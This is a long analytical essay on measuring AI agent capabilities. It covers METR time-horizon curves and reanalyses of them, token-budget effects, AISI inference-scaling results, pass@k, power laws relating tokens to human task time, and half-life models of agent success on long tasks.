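Their second is an item-response model, the standard tool for scoring exams. It estimates the difficulty of each task from which agents passed it, and the ability of each agent from which tasks it passed, both at once:

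log-odds of success = agent's ability − β × task's difficulty

task's difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + the task's own deviation

The function f is again a spline that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The other two terms allow one hour-long task to be much harder than another, and allow related tasks to be hard or easy together. The model also accounts for the agreement between repeated runs, so eight identical results don't count as eight independent pieces of evidence.

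The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for these agents than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. An agent with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success at every task length.

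To check whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian fitted each model on four-fifths of the 79 task families and predicted the results on the rest, rotating until every family had been held out. Both of their models beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from predictions for GPT-4-era agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters most. For the strongest agents, all three methods give nearly the same curve, so current horizon estimates don't need revising.

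In the January suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. A small change in measured success can move the horizon a long way in the flat stretch, so the drop probably reflects only a small change in how capable GPT-4 appeared. The post-2023 trend line starts from these models.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth METR found, but their reanalysis casts some doubt on its horizon lengths in hours. The abilities estimated by their second model, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show ability well but with slightly wrong hours on its axis.

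For projects that last weeks, the horizon depends on the shape of f beyond 30 hours, which is unknown. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line must continue. If difficulty were flat between 40 and 400 hours, perhaps because long projects mostly contain more of the same work as short ones, a modest improvement could raise the horizon tenfold. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, the horizon could stall while agents kept getting better. The 228-task suite can't distinguish these cases, and METR's standard curve would not show a departure from the straight line even with longer tasks, because it assumes a straight line throughout.

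### A few tasks can decide the result

The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in that range, so a few failures can distort a model's estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic was avoiding training in that area because of its dangers. If so, one company's policy on cybersecurity visibly affected a chart that many people read as a measure of general progress.

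The task topics are public, so a company could also train on similar material, either deliberately or because it cares about the same skills. One of the original paper's authors replied that some of the post's claims were wrong, but agreed that the small number of tasks and their distribution were among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons.

A year later, the data were thinnest among the longest tasks in the suite. Cotra counts 19 tasks longer than eight hours (METR's count of 31 also includes tasks of exactly eight hours, which may explain part of the difference). Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures to show where its success rate drops below 50%, so the estimate relies more on the assumed shape of the curve.

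Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, tested how much that shape matters. These are some of the results for Opus 4.6. The figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages that Barry reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| All failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | 9 h | over 2 h |
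| One slope shared by all agents | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Human times corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

In the second row, Barry made the agent's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell by three hours. This happened because the fit heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on a one-minute task, but real agents occasionally fail at trivial things. If the curve gave such a failure a probability of one in 1,000, the penalty would be ten times as large as for a failure on a task with even odds (ln 1,000 is 6.9, and ln 2 is 0.69). A flatter curve reduces this penalty, and it crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. Failures on one-minute tasks can therefore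 lengthen an agent's estimated 50% horizon, even when that horizon is around two days.

A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect until March 2026. The software penalised steep slopes, and correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The rows for private tasks again show how much a few tasks can change the estimate. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did far better than its predecessor. On one, success rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the model is simply good at this sort of optimisation. That seems plausible, but if so, the 12-hour horizon partly depends on how many optimisation tasks METR happened to include.

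Noise in the human times can give an agent too much credit, because some of the tasks with the longest listed times are ones that someone overestimated. To correct for this, Barry added simulated noise to the human times, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to what it would be with no noise. The result is very rough, since adding as much noise as the data probably already contain changed the horizon by anything from nothing to +150%. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts works in the opposite direction, so it isn't clear whether the two corrections together would raise or lower the horizon.

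Every row of the table falls within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, although the last is at the bottom of it. A fall from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes is about two-thirds of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at the 131-day rate. That's tolerable for someone who wants a rough date. But Barry found that noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, and an error that inflates only the newest points makes recent growth look faster than it was.

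The longer tasks in the November suite should allow a more precise estimate of the upper part of the curve for current agents, if the experts' guesses about how long those tasks take are roughly right.

### The budget behind the curve

The formula for p(t) does not include the number of tokens the agent used, so it relies on METR's assumption that its token limits are high enough that raising them further would not increase the success rate. After the runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens.

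Small departures from this assumption can change the horizon a lot because the curve is so shallow. If a larger budget raised the success rate of the earlier agent with the 16-hour horizon from 50% to 60% on 16-hour tasks, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would rise from 16 to 25.6 hours.

The errors would probably also be uneven across the suite, because long tasks tend to use more tokens. A token limit that is ample for a one-hour task could cut off runs on a 20-hour one. The fitted curve would then be too steep and the 50% horizon too short. The 80% horizon would change much less because it depends more on shorter tasks.

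The limit can also distort the trend. A limit that was generous for GPT-4, which soon stopped making useful progress, might hold back a later agent that can make progress for days, and METR's chart would then understate recent growth. If METR raised the limit for newer agents, some of the measured growth would come from the higher limit. The doubling time cleanly measures improvement in the models only when both effects are small.

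It is also hard to tell whether success has stopped rising. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and classified 16 of 32 failures by OpenAI's o1 as premature abandonment, compared with 8 of 31 by an older GPT-4. An agent that gives up early never reaches its token limit, so raising the limit changes nothing and the results look like a plateau. The same agent might succeed more often in a harness that made it keep working. To find out, researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks at several token budgets and make sure it uses them.

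## Raising the compute budget and recording what changes

A long run already contains most of the information that shorter runs would provide, so researchers don't need to run an agent separately at 1, 10 and 50 million tokens. They usually run it at the highest budget available to them and record how many tokens it had used when it first reached a correct answer. They count the run as a success at that budget and every higher one. Plotting the share of successful runs against the budget gives the capability curve.

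### One long run covers many budgets

If κ is the number of tokens a run had used when it first reached a correct answer, then:

success at budget B = (number of runs with κ ≤ B) / (number of all runs)

Suppose a researcher makes ten runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each. Six reach a correct answer, after 0.4, 0.9, 3, 7, 18 and 35 million tokens, and the other four never do. The success rate is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. If the researcher had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, they would have reported 40% and missed the last two successes.

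In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) drew curves of this kind for 12 models on seven benchmarks. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models. The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five of the benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. The five were TerminalBench (jobs on a command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real code repositories), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (questions for academic experts) and HealthBench (medical conversations, which a model grades against doctors' criteria). For the other two, they used earlier AISI results on a suite of 71 short cybersecurity tasks and on The Last Ones, a single long exercise on a simulated company network.

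The harness had to make such large budgets usable. The models could read only a limited amount of text at once, and the smallest limit was 200,000 tokens, so the harness replaced older parts of a run with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. It allowed up to 999 submissions per run and prompted the agent after each one to refine its answer or try something else. It ended the run early if three answers in a row were essentially the same.

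Reading small-budget results off a long run can mislead, though. In a survey for METR, Cunningham points out that these results match those of separate runs only if the agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened and not on what it expects. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens might spend the first two million reading the codebase and writing tests. If told it had only one million, it might have tried a repair at once and succeeded. The long run would then show a success rate of zero at one million tokens, which is too low. One can check for this by repeating some of the tasks with a small limit that the agent knows about and seeing whether the results fall on the curve.

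Another error makes the curve too high. McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best submission, even when the agent had no way of knowing which one that was. The curve can therefore never fall, although agents sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that found a correct solution kept it.

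### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can use ten million tokens for one long run or for ten independent runs of one million each. The long run lets an agent build on its own work and repair its mistakes, while the short runs give it ten fresh starts.

Fresh starts alone can greatly increase the share of tasks a model solves. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a fairly weak model even then, up to 250 attempts at each of a set of software repairs. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, counting a repair as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The best system available at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

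They called this share the coverage. Programmers also know it as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If C of N recorded attempts at a task are correct, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k attempts from the N − C failures) / (ways to choose k attempts from all N)

With three successes in ten attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. Averaging over tasks gives the coverage of the benchmark.

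Coverage is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. Tests can do that in software if they are good enough, but it is much harder in mathematics without a proof checker. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 on a set of mathematics problems, the coverage of a small Llama model rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then picked one answer per problem, either by majority vote or by using a second model to score the answers. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it can't find a correct one that turns up once in a thousand samples.

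Even tests can let lucky answers through. For 11.3% of the software repairs, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same solution, and a wrong patch has 250 chances to benefit from that. (The results were similar after Brown and colleagues removed those repairs.)

McFadyen and colleagues made the fairer comparison, in which the total number of tokens stays the same. These are averages across their six models at the largest budget for each benchmark:

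| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

The ten short runs eventually come out ahead on every benchmark, but the large gains are on the two where a user would have the most trouble picking out the right answer. The researchers had an answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, which someone who needs the answer wouldn't have.

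The HealthBench gain deserves extra suspicion because the grading model was noisy. When two stronger judges agreed on an answer, the grading model's score was too high by more than 0.2 in 17% of cases, on a scale that runs to 1. Picking the best of ten attempts favors these errors. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because about as many scores were too low, but that is true only of an average. If the errors were independent, an answer 0.2 below the pass mark would have about an 84% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The errors tend to cluster on the same questions, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

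When an agent works with files and tools, a run is useless if it is too short to finish the job. If a job takes three million tokens, ten runs of one million all fail. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This is consistent with models getting better at sustained work, and it suggests that tests on days-long tasks should use most of their tokens for longer runs rather than more runs.

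An agent can also retry within a single run, and the gain again depends on whether it gets feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was smaller, with gains of 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that longer runs reached a plateau, while parallel runs produced correct answers that the agents then failed to choose.

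### How much the larger budgets added

AISI published its first results in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and the security firm Irregular each ran models from before and during November 2025 on their own private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

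Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points for 25 times the tokens, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, gaining another 25 points, to reach 55%, would require 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to determine the exact success rates.

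McFadyen and colleagues then measured how much agents gain beyond the limits that other evaluators typically use. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, because some increases were much larger than others.

| Benchmark | Typical limit | Raised to | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
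| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little headroom left. That looks right for SWE-Bench Pro but not for TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only 37% and the success rate was climbing almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference, and every model's score had levelled off within the usual 16,000. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

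AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an overview from mid-2026, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is almost certainly a relative increase, though AISI doesn't specify; 25 percentage points would be a much bigger effect. The overview also reports an increase of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, where it raises Humanity's Last Exam only to 5 million tokens. The average gain on that benchmark from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was only 11.9 points, so the last part of that range can't have added 22 points. On FrontierMath, a gain of 11.7 points to reach 62.5% is a relative increase of 23%, close to the reported 22%. If the software figure is relative too, success rose from about 53% to 66%, or roughly 13 points.

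### The same agent with two time horizons

AISI also estimates time horizons for cybersecurity, using the 80% success rate and a logistic fit like METR's. It limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task, as it explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. The limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it agents succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon at that budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

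The later overview nevertheless estimates horizons at 50 million tokens. At that budget, the frontier 80% horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and the trend for models released over the previous year is about 60% steeper. A slope 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

The trend steepens because older models gain less from the larger budget. With the small budget, AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, and a line from there to 2 hours covers 2.9 doublings. A line that is 60% steeper over the same period and ends at 14 hours has to start at about 33 minutes. The larger budget would therefore have only about doubled the horizon of a model at the start of the line, while multiplying the newest models' horizon by seven.

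The direction of this effect is convincing, but the 14-hour estimate is uncertain. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the estimate is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few of their human times come from timed experts. The 2-hour estimate is also odd, because Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. Either it failed often enough on shorter tasks to lower the fitted curve, or the 2 hours comes from a trend line that lies below the best model's result. A forecaster can safely conclude that a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens hides a good deal of recent progress, but the exact factor of seven is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

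### What newer models do better

If a new model only needed a quarter of the tokens, its curve would be the old model's curve shifted to the left, and the old model could match it with four times the budget. If the new model can solve tasks that the old one can't solve at all, giving the old model a larger budget won't help.

McFadyen and colleagues separated these possibilities task by task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it. For those tasks they then measured reliability (the share of runs that succeed) and efficiency (the output tokens that successful runs needed). This table converts their regression results into the change from the oldest to the newest model on a task of average difficulty:

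| Benchmark | Tasks within reach | Success rate on those tasks | Output tokens to solve them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
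| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

They conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. The results on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam clearly support this, though FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. But the fourfold saving in tokens on the cyber tasks was substantial, and the saving was still 60% on the tasks that every model could solve.

A token limit can also make a gain in efficiency look like a new ability. If an old model needs 15 million tokens for a task and a new one needs 8 million, a limit of 10 million makes the old model seem unable to do the task. This could matter on TerminalBench, where 39% of failed runs used up their tokens even when the agent got feedback. On FrontierMath, only about one in seven failed runs used up its tokens, so most of the older models' failures there had another cause.

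Progress isn't uniform either. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### A curve for a single open problem

A capability curve can also describe a single task, with the probability of solving it on the vertical axis. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed for decades that this number could grow only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements in which the number grows as n raised to a power greater than 1. After mathematicians checked the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of compute and plotted how often they succeeded.

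*On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) compared that curve with the success rate expected from independent attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, a second attempt raises the chance to 9.75%, and doubling the number of attempts can never more than double the chance of success. The success rate of OpenAI's model rose faster than this as the model reasoned for longer, so on this problem extra tokens helped more when they extended one attempt than when they were spent on new ones. Rybin also guesses that the original solution took one or two million tokens, assuming that OpenAI's 120-page summary of the reasoning was a twentieth of the full length.

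OpenAI chose this problem for the curve because a model had already solved it, so the curve doesn't represent open problems in general. For minor open problems, Rybin puts the success rate of a single attempt by GPT-5.5 Pro at 0.4%, and suspects this mostly means that the model can solve a few of them, not that each has a 0.4% chance. If so, repeated attempts would solve few additional problems. The problem OpenAI chose also has no human completion time to compare with the token count, since people had worked on it for nearly 80 years without settling it.

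### Telling a plateau from a budget that was too small

McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate at the full budget with the rate at half the budget, then rescale the difference to a tenfold increase in budget. If the result is under one percentage point, they treat the curve as having levelled off. By this rule, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the short cyber tasks were still improving at the full budget.

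The rule is very sensitive to chance. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, a slope of one point per tenfold increase in compute means a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling, or one and a half runs out of 500. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, a single extra success in the last doubling gives a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase. Researchers should therefore put a confidence interval on the slope before calling a plateau, and do more runs if a single success would change the verdict.

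Evaluators should also look at why the failed runs ended. If most ran out of tokens, the budget was probably too small. If most stopped early or kept repeating an answer, a larger budget won't help in the same harness, but better feedback or a different prompt might. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% of failed runs with feedback used up their tokens, so the flat curve shows where these agents got stuck in this harness, which may not be the models' limit.

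The average score can level off even when some long tasks remain unsolved because no run had enough tokens to finish them. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have made every model look incapable of finishing it. Running a few of the longest unsolved tasks at several times the normal limit is worthwhile before declaring a plateau.

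AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose three of ten runs solve a hard task, after 12, 15 and 18 million tokens, and the other seven have not solved it by 50 million. With a limit of 10 million tokens, no run succeeds. Counting the failed runs, a limit of 18 million uses 57 million tokens per success, and a limit of 50 million uses 132 million. The best limit for a buyer is therefore 18 million, but only for the successes already observed. A model that could solve the task more often with 100 million tokens would produce the same figures up to 50 million.

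Sometimes the plateau lies beyond the evaluator's compute budget. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown proposed that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute instead of single scores. He said in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) that recent models can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks. He suggested measuring up to an affordable budget and projecting the rest from the slope, but noted that there was little research on how well this works. Until there is more research, a curve that is still rising supports only a lower bound, such as "at least 60% with 50 million tokens".

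## How the tokens needed grow with human time

The most direct evidence, from AISI, indicates that the tokens an agent needs grow in proportion to the time a task takes a human, or somewhat more slowly. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own short cybersecurity tasks and, for each task, found the successful run that used the fewest tokens. These minimums followed a power law in human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. On this trend, an agent that needs 3 million tokens for a one-hour job would need roughly 13 to 24 million for an eight-hour job.

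### What the power law predicts

For a task that takes a person t hours, the formula is:

tokens needed = A × t^b

A is the number of tokens for a one-hour task, and b is the exponent. Doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by 2^b, which is 1.6 if b is 0.7 and 2 if b is 1. This table sets A at 3 million tokens, purely as an illustration:

| Human time | Tokens if b = 0.7 | Tokens if b = 1 |
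|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 170,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 hour | 3 million | 3 million |
| 8 hours | 13 million | 24 million |
| 40 hours | 40 million | 120 million |

The range of exponents alone makes the token estimate at 40 hours uncertain by a factor of three. With ten times the token budget, an agent can complete tasks ten times as long if b is 1, or 27 times as long if b is 0.7, provided it can do them at all. AISI thinks success rates keep rising smoothly with the budget partly because each increase is enough for another batch of longer tasks.

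AISI gave the exponent in a note to its mid-2026 overview and said the full analysis was forthcoming. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, supports the idea that each task has its own token requirement. In two agent evaluations, they found that the number of tokens needed to succeed on a given task varied little on a logarithmic scale.

Human time is much less useful for predicting how many tokens a single job will take. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use on the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified with experts' estimates of how long each would take. The rank correlation was only 0.32, so of two repairs with different ratings, the one rated longer used more tokens roughly two times in three. About 11% of the repairs rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average repair rated at under 15 minutes. This is compatible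 with AISI's result, because most of these repairs differ in length by much less than AISI's tasks do, and over a narrow range the variation between individual tasks obscures the trend. An evaluator can use the power law to set a token budget for a whole suite, but it is too imprecise for estimating a single repair.

### Thousands, millions and billions

AISI also summarises its result in words. A minute of human work costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour costs millions, and a week runs into billions. If each step means a factor of 1,000, the exponents are:

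- from a minute to an hour, ln 1,000 / ln 60 = 1.7
- from an hour to a 40-hour week, ln 1,000 / ln 40 = 1.9

With an exponent of 1.9, doubling the length of a task would nearly quadruple the tokens needed, compared with an increase of about 1.6 to 2 times for exponents of 0.7 to 1.0.

The most likely explanation is that the summary is worded imprecisely. Read loosely, it fits 400,000 tokens for a minute, 25 million for an hour and 1 billion for a week, which are almost exactly proportional to human time. But the summary fits only exponents near the top of AISI's range. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so going from under a million tokens to at least a billion, a more than 1,000-fold increase, requires an exponent of at least 0.89.

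The figure for a week also lies beyond the tasks in the plot. METR's longest task takes about 30 hours, and the longest of AISI's short cyber tasks takes 12 hours. AISI may have taken its figure of billions of tokens from much larger programming projects, where an agent used up to a billion tokens. That would combine the minimum number of tokens an agent needed on one set of tasks with the maximum it used on another.

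Errors in the human times can't explain much of the gap. Random errors flatten a fitted slope, but they would lower the exponent by only about 6% if the tasks were spread evenly over 17 doublings of human time and the times were typically off by a factor of 2.3.

Some of AISI's results suggest that "millions for an hour" is too high for the successes that used the fewest tokens. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the short cyber tasks rated at eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens. The illustrative formula gives 13 to 24 million for eight hours, five to ten times as many. For tasks of up to a day or so, the fitted exponent is a better guide than the verbal summary, but A has to be estimated for the particular agent and kind of task.

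### What the cheapest successes leave out

No one can know in advance which successful run will use the fewest tokens. Suppose one of ten runs solves a task using 20 million tokens, and the other nine each use 50 million and fail. The plot would show 20 million, but the ten runs together would have used 470 million tokens to produce one solution.

Taking the minimum can also make the slope too steep, because an easy task's minimum comes from many successful runs, while a hard task may have only one. If successful runs on a task typically vary in token use by a factor of 1.65 either way, the shortest of 50 would use about a third as many tokens as a typical one. If the easiest tasks take people a minute and the hardest take ten hours, this effect alone would add nearly 0.2 to the exponent.

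Omitting unsolved tasks shifts the slope in the opposite direction. The plot shows the fewest tokens used in a successful run, so it leaves out tasks that no agent solved, which probably take longer and need more tokens than average. If AISI started from METR's suite of 228 tasks, 17 are missing, and they could make up more than half of the 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or longer.

Token limits have the same effect. If the first hour takes 3 million tokens, METR's 2025 limit of about 8 million would cut off a typical task longer than three or four hours. A 16-hour task could then appear in the plot only if it used unusually few tokens for its length. This bias is worst among the longest tasks, so for multi-day work it could matter more than the effect of taking minimums, although the two may partly cancel.

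The exponent could also change with newer models. On AISI's short cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' token savings were larger on harder tasks, which would flatten the slope over time. That difference was less stable when they looked only at tasks every model could solve. AISI expects the minimum may move as models improve. It has tested the relationship only in software and cybersecurity.

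### Projects that take people days or weeks

The minimum for The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour network exercise, is 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. The illustrative formula gives 24 to 60 million tokens, so the result is consistent with the power law, but it comes from one task whose human time is an estimate. The exercise has 32 milestones, and three of the five models tested were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

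The best-known test for longer projects is *MirrorCode*, which the research organisation Epoch AI built with METR. An agent must recreate an entire program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly on a set of tests, some of them hidden. One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to recreate it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

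Two to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 working hours, for which the illustrative formula gives 64 million to 2 billion tokens. We could therefore learn little about the exponent even from an exact token count for gotree. MirrorCode does show that agents can make use of very large token budgets. AISI cites a model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode to make progress that earlier models could not. If that work would have taken a person four weeks, the agent used about 6 million tokens per human hour, four times the minimum rate on The Last Ones.

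In its paper, Epoch AI allowed a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, with no time limit. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens but has a seven-day limit, which would have stopped that run.

Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in the results The Decoder reported, at 56%, so the successes are again a selected group. Models may also have memorised some of the original programs in training, which could reduce the tokens they need and raise their scores. Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, because agents recreated several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did.

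Token use varies widely on SWE-Marathon, another benchmark of project-sized programming. Rishi Desai of Abundant AI reported in a talk that the average attempt used 31 million tokens and the longest used 877 million. The best agent's success rate at the time was 26%. If its attempts used the average number of tokens, it needed about 120 million tokens per success, counting failed attempts.

### Does success have a half-life?

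The cost of a success depends on how often attempts fail as well as on how many tokens each attempt uses. A simple model of failure comes from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in the time a person would take. If h is the agent's half-life, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

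p(t) = 0.5^(t / h)

The half-life is the same as the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps, each with an independent chance of ruining the whole attempt. It would also mean agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

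The model roughly fitted METR's early data, with one fewer parameter than METR's own curve. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a quarter to a sixth, so success falls off sooner on short tasks than the model predicts. Human success rates depart from the model more clearly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the model predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of tasks of that length.

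Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible model, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can rise or fall as the task goes on:

p(t) = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

A k of 1 gives the half-life model, and a k below 1 means that the failure rate falls. Hamilton found values below 1 for every agent, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate in February 2026. The difference is large for multi-day tasks, as these figures for an agent with an eight-hour horizon show:

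| Model | Success at 1 hour | At 40 hours | At 80 hours | Attempts per success at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 92% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 32 |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 90% | 5.2% | 0.4% | 19 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 82% | 16% | 6.3% | 6 |
| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 86% | 20% | 12% | 5 |

Hamilton's model and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, because most of the evidence lies near the middle, where they agree.

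Neither curve proves that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote. For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 64 hours on half of its tasks and 2 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 49% at eight hours and 32% at 40 hours, whereas a single eight-hour half-life would predict only 3% at 40 hours. The average holds up because almost all the long tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task.

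The distinction matters when estimating how many attempts a task needs. An average success rate of 32% suggests about three attempts per success, but in this example the easier 40-hour tasks need 1.5 attempts on average and the harder ones need about a million. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task in METR's data agree much more often than independent runs would, which suggests such a mixture.

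Ord's original model fits better in tests that use a single kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of generated tasks over 10,664 runs. A constant failure rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the success rate typically stayed near perfect up to a critical length and then fell sharply. The study compared the constant rate only with a threshold and a straight line, so it could have missed a gradual change in the rate.

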